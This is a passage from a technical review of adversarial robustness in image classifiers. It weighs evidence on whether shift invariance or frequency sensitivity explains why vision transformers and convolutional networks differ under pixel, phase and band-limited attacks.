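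*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) instead reports that convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets often performed best, and that hybrid models also did well. It covers 40 pretrained networks, which were fine-tuned (trained further) on each of six small datasets. With two forms of adversarial training and three fine-tuning procedures, this made 1,440 configurations. Training used ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. The tests added AutoAttack in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, which were not used in adversarial fine-tuning, and 11 common corruptions such as blur and snow.

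The study tuned its networks more carefully than earlier benchmarks, which it criticizes for training every network with the same settings. However, ConvNeXt is the only purely convolutional design among its largest networks, which have 80 to 90 million weights, so the finding at that size may be more about ConvNeXt than about convolution. The study's notion of robust generalization also covers common corruptions as well as attacks, and the same network may not do best on both. Larger networks and training sets could change the order again.

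Under adversarial training, neither architecture has kept a lead when the training recipe, the model it was compared with or the test changed. The comparison is less settled for standard training with tiny perturbation budgets, where the best-matched measurements are still from Bai and colleagues and Bhojanapalli and colleagues in 2021. In those measurements, transformers range from about 12 points ahead to 4 points behind, depending mostly on the pretraining.

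## Whether shift invariance predicts robustness when other factors are held fixed

If shift invariance makes networks easier to attack, raising only a network's invariance should lower its robust accuracy. The comparisons with AlexNet and with transformers cannot test this, because those networks also differ from the ResNets in depth, pooling, clean accuracy or training data. The padding experiment changes much less. But Singla and colleagues trained each padded network separately, and a network that averages over positions may learn to rely on different image frequencies from one that does not. This could account for part of the drop in robustness. Other experiments change only the data, replace one kind of layer, redesign a transformer or vary how far the training images move.

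### Signals that reverse the ranking

Singla and colleagues used two synthetic datasets, one of random signals and one of pure waves, to show that the prediction cannot hold for all data. The waves are sin 2πkx and cos 2πkx, with k odd in one class and even in the other. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance from a signal to its adversarial example, where n is the number of signals in each class.

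| Signals | Network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random | Shift-invariant | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves | Fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves | Shift-invariant | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

On random signals, the fully connected network tolerates perturbations about three times as large as the shift-invariant convolutional network does, but on waves the convolutional network tolerates perturbations two to three times as large.

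A shifted wave is a mixture of two fixed waves. For a shift s,

sin 2πk(x + s) = cos(2πks) · sin 2πkx + sin(2πks) · cos 2πkx.

For a fixed shift s, cos(2πks) and sin(2πks) are constants, so every shift of a wave lies in the two-dimensional space spanned by sin 2πkx and cos 2πkx. Both of these waves are already in the class, so including every shift adds no dimensions. A random signal contains every frequency, so its shifts span all 2,000 dimensions.

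Every wave in the dataset averages to zero, so by Theorem 1 no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate the two classes. The convolutional network must have used a nonlinear feature. A nonlinear feature can be shift-invariant and still separate the classes, because a shift changes the phase of a wave but not its magnitude. For example, a classifier could ignore position without losing accuracy by comparing the total strength of the odd frequencies with that of the even ones.

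Singla and colleagues interpret the results on the two datasets to mean that shift invariance reduces robustness when the shifts add dimensions. This fits the difference between the datasets, but not all the results within them. When n grew from 50 to 200, the waves in each class spanned four times as many dimensions, yet the convolutional network's average distance rose from 0.272 to 0.326.

A shift-invariant classifier could be much more robust than the convolutional network on the random signals. Random directions in 2,000 dimensions are almost at right angles, and so are their shifted copies. If the signals have length one, copies from opposite classes are therefore about 1.4 apart. A classifier that compared each input with every stored copy and chose the class of the nearest would tolerate perturbations larger than 0.5. Invariance ruled out the linear boundaries, but the convolutional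 network fell to 0.033 because training happened to find a boundary very close to the signals, not because invariance required it.

The third dataset, in which the signals of a class share a component of size p, separates dimension from margin. Each signal adds a unit vector of its own, at right angles to all the others. For a flat boundary, the largest possible distance from the signals is

√(p²/2 + 1/(2n)).

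Without the shared part (p = 0), the formula gives 0.100, 0.071 and 0.050 for n = 50, 100 and 200. The fully connected network's measured distances were 0.106, 0.080 and 0.060, so the shrinking linear margin accounts for nearly all of the decline. With p = 0.3, the formula predicts a fall of 7% between n = 50 and n = 200, and the measured distance fell by 6%. This is good evidence that margin matters more than dimension, although it comes only from networks that are not shift-invariant.

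Whether shift invariance reduces robustness therefore depends on whether the classes still differ in the same way after a shift. Photographs resemble both kinds of signal. They contain every frequency, like the random signals, but most of their energy is in the low frequencies, so a one-pixel shift changes them little. Only experiments with photographs can show which resemblance matters more for robustness.

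### Aliasing

In a convolutional network, engineers can raise shift invariance by changing only the layers that shrink the feature maps. Zhang points out that the usual versions of these layers don't meet the condition of the sampling theorem, that a wave must be sampled more than twice per cycle to be recorded faithfully. Waves too fine for the new grid then reappear as coarser ones, which is called aliasing. For example, if a layer keeps every second value of the signal 1, −1, 1, −1, it outputs 1, 1. If the signal is first shifted by one place, the layer outputs −1, −1. The alternating signal has become a constant whose sign depends on where the signal started.

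Aliasing matters to both architectural explanations because it makes the output depend on exact position and lets fine perturbations affect how the network processes the whole image. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a network may mistake local, uncorrelated perturbations for global changes. Removing aliasing should therefore make a network more shift-invariant and less sensitive to high frequencies, so robustness should fall if the shift explanation is right and rise if the frequency explanation is right.

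Zhang's remedy is to blur each feature map before discarding values. In his example, ordinary pooling turns 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into either 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1, depending on the starting position. If the layer instead takes the larger value at every position, blurs the result with the weights ¼, ½, ¼, and then keeps every second value, the two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. These are still not shifted copies of each other, but they have the same average, which is all that global average pooling would keep. On ImageNet, blurring raised shift consistency and, to Zhang's surprise, clean accuracy.

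Chaman and Dokmanić avoid the blur in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, compares the candidate grids of values (two for a signal, four for an image) and keeps the one with the largest ℓ2 norm. In Zhang's example it would keep 1, 1, 1, 1 from either starting position. This gives exact invariance to circular shifts by whole pixels without filtering anything out, so the method could separate invariance from frequency better than blurring does. It would still be an imperfect control, because when two grids have nearly equal norms, a tiny perturbation can switch the choice, which might help an attacker for reasons unrelated to the margin.

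### Low-pass pooling under attack

Grabinski and colleagues ran adversarial attacks on networks with reduced aliasing. Their pooling layer takes the Fourier transform of a feature map, keeps the lower half of the frequencies in each direction, and transforms the result back into a map of half the width and height. This removes the frequencies that the smaller grid could not represent.

An 18-layer ResNet trained on clean CIFAR-10 images with ordinary pooling had a shift consistency of 86.5%. Training it with the new low-pass layer instead raised this to 94.5%. Robust accuracy under PGD also rose, from 7.2% to 10.0% with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 and from 6.7% to 11.3% with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

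This contradicts the simple prediction, since the more invariant network was slightly harder to attack. The comparison is also fairly well controlled, with the same data and nearly the same architecture. But Grabinski and colleagues call the gains marginal, and they come from one type of network on one dataset of small images. More importantly, the new layer also removes high frequencies, so invariance could have lowered robustness by a few points while the filtering raised it by more.

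Their experiments with adversarial training also include two kinds of blurring. They trained with single-step FGSM attacks, which takes little compute but risks "catastrophic overfitting", where the network learns to resist that one attack but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. In the table, shift consistency was measured on networks with standard training, and robust accuracy on the same designs after FGSM training.

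| Pooling (CIFAR-10) | Shift consistency (%) | AutoAttack, 1/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5 | 53.1 | 0.0 |
| Zhang's blur | 86.2 | 66.9 | 0.1 |
| Learned blur | 91.5 | 39.0 | 0.0 |
| Low-pass (Grabinski and colleagues) | 94.5 | 80.6 | 36.7 |

Consistency does not predict how the networks rank in robustness, either directly or inversely. The network with the learned blur was more consistent and less robust than the one with ordinary pooling, as the shift explanation predicts, but the most consistent network was also by far the most robust.

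The size of that lead reflects training more than shift invariance. At 8/255, the other three networks had collapsed from catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, none of the networks collapsed, and the low-pass layer's lead over ordinary pooling was only about 4 points (15.4% against 11.1%). On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network trained with multi-step PGD was also slightly more robust than the low-pass network trained with FGSM. The new layer seems mainly to keep FGSM training, which takes less compute than PGD training, from failing.

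After FGSM training, attacks on the ordinary network consisted of fine patterns, while attacks on the low-pass network altered the broad structure of the image. So the low-pass layer changed frequency sensitivity as well as shift invariance, and these experiments don't show which change produced the gain.

### Redesigned transformers

The reverse test is to make vision transformers fully shift invariant. If ordinary ones are robust because their shift invariance is weak, this should lower their adversarial robustness toward that of convolutional networks.

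Rojas-Gomez and colleagues built the necessary networks by extending adaptive grids. Their patch step tries starting the grid at every position within a patch and keeps the grid that scores highest on a measure that shifts do not affect, so it produces the same patches wherever the image sits. They choose the windows for window-based attention similarly, and they measure relative positions around a circle so that a patch that wraps from one edge to the opposite one keeps its distance from the others. But they designed these networks for consistent labels and accurate segmentation, and they tested accuracy and shift consistency, not resistance to small pixel changes.

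*Alias-Free ViT* comes closer to a usable experiment because it compares three versions of one transformer, XCiT. One is ordinary, one uses adaptive polyphase sampling in its patch step, and one uses low-pass filters throughout. At the small model size, their clean accuracies are 82.0%, 81.3% and 81.8%, and their consistencies under whole-pixel circular shifts are 91.4%, 100% and 99.5%. Both modified versions gain invariance, but only the last adds low-pass filters, so attacking all three with PGD or AutoAttack would show whether invariance lowers robustness and whether filtering compensates. However, the paper's "adversarial" tests only let the attacker move the image.

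The distinction is easy to miss because papers on invariance often use "robustness" to mean resistance to the transformation a network is designed to handle. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that rotation-equivariant networks were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than ordinary ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A network that gives rotated images the same label should resist these attacks even if its decision boundary is close in other directions.

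### Whether trained transformers are less invariant at all

The shift explanation also needs transformers to be less invariant than convolutional networks after training, and the largest survey of trained networks does not support this. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured 410 image classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and mixers, which combine information across patches without attention. They used the Lie derivative, which for a classifier is the rate at which its scores change as the image begins to move:

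d/dt f(x shifted by t), at t = 0.

The local equivariance error is the square of this quantity, averaged over images and divided by the number of scores. It is zero for a network whose scores do not change under tiny shifts. Unlike a test that moves images by whole pixels, it also detects the effects of shifts smaller than a pixel, where aliasing shows up most.

Gruver and colleagues found that more accurate networks had lower error, whatever their architecture. At equal accuracy, they found no significant difference between convolutional networks and the others, and many transformers had less error than many convolutional networks. They saw a similar pattern when they used shift consistency instead, with shifts of up to 10 pixels. The 4 to 5 point lead that Singla and colleagues found for two BiT networks over ViT-B/16 therefore seems specific to those models.

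A breakdown of the error by layer helps explain why convolution gives so little advantage. In the transformers, the patch step contributed the most error, while in the convolutional networks much of it came from downsampling and from nonlinear functions such as ReLU. A nonlinear function puts corners into a smooth wave, which creates higher frequencies. Some of these are too high for the grid to represent, so they alias even in a layer that doesn't downsample. Both architectures apply such functions many times.

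Adding Zhang's blur to a ResNet-50 reduced the error, but larger models, more data and better training recipes could reduce it as much or more. For ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, one improved recipe relied on MixUp and CutMix, which have no obvious connection with shifts. DeiT's recipe included these and other augmentations that the standard ResNet recipe lacked, so the early comparisons between architectures may have unintentionally varied learned invariance.

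One could reply that robustness depends on built-in invariance rather than on the invariance that shift tests measure. In the white-dot example, the attack works because the network adds up evidence from every position, and a transformer might learn to label shifted images consistently without doing that. Built-in invariance also holds for any input, whereas learned invariance may fail on unfamiliar ones. Gruver and colleagues found more error on test images than on training images, and more still on medical images. But the increase was comparable in convolutional networks and transformers, which suggests that much of the convolutional networks' invariance is learned too. And if measured invariance is irrelevant, the low consistency scores of AlexNet and ViT-B/16 no longer support the explanation, which then rests only on the theorems and the experiments on small networks.

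How networks rank by shift invariance can also depend on the type of shift. Among the transformers that *Alias-Free ViT* compares, the plain ViT's performance dropped most when an attacker could move the crop by up to six pixels, but it did better than the ordinary XCiT, Swin and CvT under shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

### Training on shifted images

The best support for the shift explanation on realistic images comes from changing the training data instead of the network. Kamath and colleagues trained a series of convolutional networks on randomly shifted images, increasing the maximum shift from one network to the next. For a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the maximum ranged from zero to half the image width. As the maximum grew, the networks' predictions stayed the same under larger translations but changed more often under PGD attacks. The same happened with rotations and with networks designed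 to be rotation-equivariant. The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

Here the architecture stays fixed while invariance rises and robustness falls, as Singla and colleagues predict. But the task also gets harder. Kamath and colleagues filled the vacated part of a shifted image with black, so an image shifted by half its width and half its height keeps only a quarter of its content. A network that must recognize a dog from its hind legs may have to use weaker clues, which could bring the decision boundary closer even if the change in position had no effect of its own. Circular shifts would be a better test because they lose no content.

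The amount of added invariance may explain why this result differs from that of Grabinski and colleagues. Training on large translations makes the network give the same label to images that are far apart. The low-pass layer is added to a ResNet that already averages over all positions, and it removes the remaining inconsistencies under small shifts. If invariance reduces robustness, the reduction should be much larger in the translation experiment. But lost image content could explain the fall in robustness there, and filtering could explain the rise with the low-pass layer. In that case, invariance itself might not reduce robustness in either experiment.

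Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off, in a simple statistical model. Each example has one strong clue, which points to the correct class with probability p and which shifting does not affect. It also has d weak clues, normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a mean of 2/√d or −2/√d depending on the class. Their positions follow a code that changes under cyclic shifts, so a classifier tuned to the original positions does worse on shifted data. If a classifier is correct on a share 1 − η of the shifted examples, its accuracy under attack is at most

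1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p.

With p = 0.7 and 97% accuracy on shifted examples, the limit is about 58%. A classifier that used only the strong clue would be right 70% of the time on both shifted examples and attacked ones.

The classifier loses robustness here because high accuracy requires the weak clues, and an attacker can reverse the average of each one by changing it by 4/√d. The proof adapts an earlier result on the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. It is closer to the idea of fragile but predictive detail than to Theorem 1, where requiring shift invariance alone shrinks the margin.

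The trade-off also appears when researchers start from adversarial robustness. *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) trained classifiers on images altered to contain only the features that adversarially robust networks use. These classifiers were more vulnerable to spatial attacks than classifiers trained on the original images, even when their architecture was designed to handle spatial transformations. A shared cause could produce this pattern without either kind of robustness directly reducing the other.

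Some of the conflict depends on the training procedure. Kamath and colleagues found that training for one kind of robustness and then the other made the network lose the first. They got a better balance by attacking randomly transformed images from the start and gradually increasing both the transformations and the perturbations. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) found that alternating between attacks was critical to balancing the two, but its best combined model still fell short of specialized models in nearly every setting.

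## Whether attacks chosen by frequency reverse the ranking

Transformers may withstand the usual pixel attacks better because they are harder to fool in general, or only because their weaknesses are at lower frequencies, where these attacks place little of their perturbation. If the second explanation is right, an attacker who chooses the frequencies should be able to narrow the gap or reverse it.

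### Filtering a finished attack

Shao and colleagues filtered the perturbation after PGD had finished, and the low-frequency part did about equal damage to a vision transformer and a ResNet. In this kind of test, a band can look harmless only because the attack put little of its budget there. For example, suppose a linear classifier's score depends on one low-frequency wave with a weight of 3 and one high-frequency wave with a weight of 4. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the best attack changes the waves in proportion to their weights, by 0.6 and 0.8, and moves the score by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. After low-pass filtering, only the 0.6 remains, which moves the score by 1.8. Putting the whole budget into the low-frequency wave would move it by 3.

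For weights w_L and w_H, the filtered attack moves the score by w_L²/√(w_L² + w_H²), while an attack confined to the low band moves it by w_L. Filtering therefore understates a network's sensitivity to one band most when the network is much more sensitive to the other.

Filtering an attack can also rank two networks in the wrong order. Suppose another classifier has a low-frequency weight of 2 and a high-frequency weight of 0. Its filtered attack moves the score by 2, compared with 1.8 for the earlier classifier with weights 3 and 4, so it looks weaker at low frequencies. But attacks confined to the low band would move its score by 2 and the earlier classifier's by 3. The earlier classifier resembles the usual picture of a convolutional network and the new one resembles the usual picture of a transformer, so filtering may exaggerate a transformer's weakness at low frequencies.

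The remedy is to optimize inside the band. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, did this with a version of PGD that takes the cosine transform of the gradient at every step, deletes the coefficients outside the chosen band and transforms the rest back. The attack then spends its whole budget in the band. (With an ℓ2 budget the perturbation stays inside the band, but with an ℓ∞ budget the sign step lets some of it leak out.)

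Maiya and colleagues also object to experiments that filter the attacked image instead of the perturbation. Removing high frequencies from an attacked image may restore the right label, but low frequencies can't be tested the same way, because removing them also removes much of what identifies the object.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) had already explained why a low-frequency search should succeed. They added noise to CIFAR-10 images one wave at a time and found that a convolutional network with standard training was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An attacker searching low frequencies should therefore find errors easily. For the same reason, Yin and colleagues expected no real protection from JPEG compression, which removes fine detail and was the basis of several failed defences.

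### Attacks on pixels, magnitude and phase

Gihyun Kim, Juyeop Kim and Jong-Seok Lee made the most direct attempt to find attacks that favour convolutional networks, in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*. Each of their attacks changes only the Fourier magnitudes, only the Fourier phases or only the pixel values of an image. The magnitude attack multiplies the contrast of each wave that makes up the image by a separate factor. The phase attack adds an angle to each wave's phase, which moves its stripes sideways without changing their contrast. The pixel attack adds a number to each pixel value.

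All three attacks minimize

λ · ‖X′ − X‖₂ − CE(f(X′), y),

where X is the original image, X′ the attacked one, f the classifier, y the correct label and CE the usual classification loss. A large λ makes the attack keep the change small, and a small λ lets it concentrate on fooling the network. Running each attack with eight values of λ between 1 and 1,000,000 gives a curve of success rate against the size of the change.

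Kim and colleagues measure that size by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of image quality. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE),

where MSE is the average squared change per pixel value. A higher PSNR means a fainter change, and an increase of 20 decibels (dB) means that the typical change is ten times smaller. The scale lets them compare attacks that have no common budget, since an angle and a pixel value are different units. Three other measures of image quality, designed to follow human perception more closely, gave similar trends.

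The attacked images came from a 2017 adversarial-attack competition. Of the pixel, phase and magnitude attacks, the pixel attack was the strongest against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and the phase attack was the strongest against the plain vision transformers and Swin-B. The robustness ranking also depended on the attack. Where success rates were fairly high, the transformers resisted the pixel attack as well as the ResNets or better, but were more vulnerable than the ResNets to the phase and magnitude attacks.

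Above 45 to 50 dB, where the changes are fainter and the attacks rarely succeed, this pattern disappeared. The plain vision transformers were about as robust as the ResNets under the phase and magnitude attacks, and the ResNets were more vulnerable than every transformer under the pixel attack.

### The size of the perturbations

The robustness gap is clearest above the limit of 45 to 50 dB, where perturbations are smaller. If an attack moves every pixel value by its full budget, a budget of 0.001 gives a PSNR of 60 dB and a budget of 0.3/255 gives about 59 dB. Shao and colleagues and Benz and colleagues found large gaps at these budgets. A full brightness step, 1/255, gives 48 dB, at which PGD already fools nearly every network with standard training. The reversal therefore appears mainly for perturbations larger than those that produced the gap.

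For the fainter perturbations, the results imply that plain vision transformers remain more robust than ResNets even against an attacker who can pick the best of the three attacks. Such an attacker can fool a ResNet at least as often as the pixel attack does, and the pixel attack fools ResNets more often than it fools any transformer. The phase and magnitude attacks fool plain transformers only about as often as they fool ResNets, which is less often than the pixel attack fools ResNets.

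For larger perturbations, the ranking is less clear. Transformers are more vulnerable than ResNets to the phase attack, but an attacker would not choose it against a ResNet. The fair comparison is between a transformer under the phase attack and a ResNet under the pixel attack. If the ranking reverses when both face the same type of attack, that does not settle which is more robust.

### Why a phase attack can beat a pixel attack

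The pixel attack can produce every image that the phase attack can, so a pixel attack that searched perfectly would do at least as well against any network. When the phase attack does better, the pixel attack has missed some adversarial examples.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the attacks did not always find the most effective changes. An attack that can change magnitude, phase and pixels together has more freedom than one that changes only one of the three, but it did no better than the pixel attack against any model. Against the transformers, changing magnitude and phase together worked less well than changing only one of them. Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra variables make the optimization harder.

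They explain the phase attack's strength by how straight a path the network's internal features follow. They move in small steps along the line from the original image to the attacked one and measure the angle by which the features turn at each step, which is zero if the features keep moving in one direction. For ViT-B and Swin-B, the features turned sharply along the pixel attack's line and hardly at all along the phase attack's line. Sharp turns would make the gradient at one point a poor guide to the next. But both lines are straight in pixel space, so the pixel attack could have followed the phase attack's line if it had found it.

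The phase attack probably finds such lines more easily because it is biased toward low frequencies from the start. Shifting the phase of a wave of magnitude M by a small angle θ changes the wave by about θM, so the same angle changes the image most at the frequencies with the most energy, which in photographs are the low ones. The pixel attack has no such initial bias, so the gradient determines which frequencies change most.

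The experiment also matters for evaluation, because pixel attacks can make a transformer look more robust than it is when they fail to find low-frequency perturbations, at least at sizes above the limit. It is unclear how much this affects AutoAttack, since Kim and colleagues compared their attacks only with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack.

### Confining the phase attack to one band

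The phase attack can also target a frequency band directly, without filtering afterwards. Against ResNet-50, changing only the highest frequencies worked better than changing all of them. This is another sign of an imperfect search, since the unrestricted attack could have left the other frequencies alone. Against ViT-B, changing only the highest frequencies worked worst and the unrestricted attack worked best. Kim and colleagues found that the unrestricted attack distorted images mainly at high frequencies for ResNet-50 and mainly at low ones for ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-S.

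The band-limited attacks are better evidence for a difference in frequency sensitivity than the filtered perturbations, because each attack was optimized for its own band. They support the frequency explanation's claim that ResNet-50 is unusually weak at high frequencies, but not its conclusion that transformers are therefore more robust overall, since the attacks also revealed an exploitable weakness at lower frequencies. The experiment tested only one transformer and one convolutional network.

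In the main comparison, the ResNets were trained only on ordinary ImageNet, while the transformers were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. This difference probably does not explain the reversal, because the extra data made a ViT-B more robust below 45 dB, which includes the range where the transformers did worse. The benefit was larger for the phase and magnitude attacks than for the pixel attack. Networks trained only on ordinary ImageNet also showed trends similar to those in the main comparison.

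### Whether transformers depend on phase

To explain the result, Kim and colleagues combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another, for every pair of images. ViT-B gave 33.92% of these mixtures the label of the image that supplied the phases, compared with only 2.04% for ResNet-50. ViT-B gave 0.26% of the mixtures the label of the image that supplied the magnitudes, and ResNet-50 gave 0.11%. Kim and colleagues conclude that transformers rely more on phase, which would make them more vulnerable when an attacker changes it.

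A general tolerance of unfamiliar images, which transformers have shown in other tests, could also explain these results. ResNet-50 gave 97.85% of the mixtures a label that belonged to neither image. When it did choose one of the two, it followed the phases 95% of the time, against 99% for ViT-B. Both networks therefore follow phase in nearly all the mixtures where they recognize either image, but ResNet-50 recognizes one far less often.

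A related experiment in the same paper, which compares shrinking magnitudes with shrinking phases, is weaker than it looks. Kim and colleagues reduced all magnitudes by the same share and found that ViT-B still reached 85.6% accuracy when only a tenth of each was left. But multiplying every magnitude by 0.1 multiplies every pixel value by 0.1, which only darkens the picture. Shrinking all the phases moves the stripes of each wave by a different distance and scrambles the picture, so it is not surprising that this does more harm.

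### DeiT with and without a convolutional teacher

Kim and colleagues' results for DeiT-S, the small transformer that Bai and colleagues had matched with ResNet-50, bear most on the role of architecture. DeiT-S can be trained by distillation, in which a network learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher network, in this case a convolutional one. The distilled DeiT-S behaved more like a ResNet than like the other transformers and was most vulnerable to the pixel attack. Without distillation, DeiT-S was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like ViT and Swin.

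The two networks have practically the same architecture, so patches and attention cannot by themselves determine which attack works best. Distillation seems to have transferred some of the teacher's weaknesses to the student. Kim and colleagues offer this explanation as an assumption, and it rests on a single pair of networks. The transfer also seems incomplete, because in their example the phase attack's distortion falls mainly on low frequencies for the distilled DeiT-S, as it does for ViT-B.

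Later summaries omit this detail. *In Transformer We Trust* (2026), a survey of how transformers fail, lists DeiT with ViT and Swin as especially vulnerable to phase perturbations and attributes the weakness to self-attention. But both versions of DeiT-S use self-attention, and the phase attack is the main weakness of only one.

A difference in frequency sensitivity between two public models may therefore come from their training, which complicates the frequency explanation. Any comparison of DeiT with ResNet-50 also has to specify the version of DeiT. If distillation from a convolutional network makes a transformer weaker under pixel attacks, it could shrink the robustness gap without any change to the architecture.

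### Filtered images on smaller datasets

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, examined which frequencies make ordinary attacks harmful on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a version of ImageNet with small images). They attacked the images, mostly with PGD at a budget of 8/255, and passed the attacked and clean images through low-pass filters of increasing width.

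When a filter let through only the low frequencies of CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional networks were about equally accurate on attacked and clean images. As the filter let through higher frequencies, their accuracy on attacked images rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell to 0%. The transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B) were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at low frequencies, and their accuracy began to fall earlier. Chen and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from middle and high frequencies for convolutional networks and from low and middle frequencies for transformers. The result held on the other two datasets and for FGSM, AutoAttack and the Carlini and Wagner attack.

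Both kinds of network dropped to 0% accuracy under the full perturbation. The experiment can therefore show which frequencies make an attack effective, but not which kind of network is more robust.

It is uncertain even whether the transformer's weakness lies at low frequencies, because Chen and colleagues filtered the attacks only after generating them. As in the linear example, PGD may put more low-frequency change into a transformer's perturbation because the transformer responds weakly to high frequencies, even if it is no more sensitive to low ones than a convolutional network. The narrowest filters also blur images heavily. A network that cannot recognize the blurred images has little accuracy for an attack to remove, so its accuracy must be about the same on attacked and clean images. Benz and colleagues found that transformers are less affected by blur, so they would have more accuracy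 to lose at low frequencies. That alone could produce a gap of 10 to 20 points.

Image size may distort the comparison too. ViT-B/16 would cut a 32-pixel CIFAR image into only four patches, so researchers usually enlarge such images first. Enlarging an image from 32 to 224 pixels puts its finest original detail at a seventh of the new maximum frequency. If Chen and colleagues enlarged the images only for the transformers, the same detail would count as low-frequency for them and high-frequency for the convolutional networks.

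They also swapped bands between attacked and clean images, so that the network always saw a complete picture. If L keeps the low frequencies and H the high ones, the low band of an attacked image x + δ together with the high band of the clean image x gives

L(x + δ) + H(x) = x + L(δ).

Replacing the clean image's low band with the adversarial image's gives the clean image plus the low-pass perturbation, so this swap is equivalent to the test that Shao and colleagues used. It avoids the problem with blur, but the result still depends on how the attack spread the perturbation's energy across frequencies. The swapping experiments used only ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell most from the middle and high bands after standard training, and from the low and middle bands after adversarial training.

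Chen and colleagues suggest from the filtering results that removing the middle and high frequencies can effectively protect convolutional networks. This would help against an attacker who does not know about the filter, but one who does can search the low frequencies, where Yin and colleagues expected to find errors easily.

### Whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency

The frequency explanation depends on attacks on convolutional networks consisting mostly of fine detail. Yin and colleagues tested this with PGD on CIFAR-10 and found that the perturbations against a network with standard training were spread fairly evenly over all frequencies. They were high-frequency only compared with photographs. After adversarial training, the perturbations shifted to lower frequencies, similar to those of photographs.

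Maiya and colleagues found that the frequencies of the gradients that guide an attack depend on the dataset. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, these gradients lay mostly at high frequencies. For networks trained on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, they lay at low to middle frequencies even before adversarial training, which concentrated them further. The pattern was the same with a VGG16 and with ℓ2 attacks. They also resized the larger images to check that image size did not explain the difference.

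Their training experiments suggest why. They trained networks on images after randomly deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10. Networks apparently need the low frequencies much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

This seems to contradict the results for ResNets on ImageNet, where high-frequency perturbations did great damage. Part of the conflict comes from different definitions of "low" and "high". Maiya and colleagues number frequencies from 0 to 63, following the 8 by 8 pixel blocks of the standard cosine transform, and call the lower half low. A pattern that repeats every 8 pixels in both directions is number 12 on this scale. If the blocks are 8 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, the pattern repeats 28 times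 across the image, and the high-pass mask of Shao and colleagues would keep it. So Maiya and colleagues could call a perturbation low-frequency when Shao and colleagues would call it high-frequency.

All of these networks were convolutional. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) includes a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, attacked with 20 steps of PGD on ImageNet at 4/255. The perturbations for the standard-trained ViT-B/16 had less high-frequency content than those for the standard-trained network in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, but the transformer still relied more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 did. The dependence on dataset and training therefore probably extends to transformers, and anyone comparing a transformer on ImageNet with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 would mistake it for an effect of architecture.

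The spectrum of a perturbation also depends on how the attacker builds it. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), the attacker changes the compressed code from which a generative model reconstructs the image, and the resulting perturbation is concentrated near the lowest frequencies. Perturbations made by attacking the pixels of the same images had much more high-frequency content. Yin and colleagues had warned that, for this reason, the statistics of adversarial perturbations are not well defined. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) still described the high-frequency and low-frequency accounts as contradictory. *Frame the adversary* (2026), which proposes attacks built from mixed spatial and frequency patterns, says that the interaction between constraint, transform and perturbation is not yet fully understood.

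### How training changes the frequencies a network uses

Adversarial training changes how both architectures rely on image frequency, and it changes the transformer more. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, tested public networks on several kinds of unusual images, including filtered ones. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-50 and XCiT-S12, which have nearly the same number of weights. The adversarial training used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

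| Network | Training | Ordinary images | High-pass images | Low-pass images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 75.8 | 33.7 | 39.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 63.9 | 30.7 | 38.5 |
| XCiT-S12 | Standard | 82.0 | 69.8 | 46.7 |
| XCiT-S12 | Adversarial | 72.3 | 37.0 | 39.8 |

With standard training, the transformer, XCiT, recognized more than twice as many high-pass images as the ResNet. It also beat the human participants, who reached 46.4%. Benz and colleagues found the opposite for plain vision transformers, which lost accuracy fastest when a filter removed the broad structure. XCiT computes attention differently from plain vision transformers and had a much more elaborate training recipe than ResNet-50, so either difference could be responsible.

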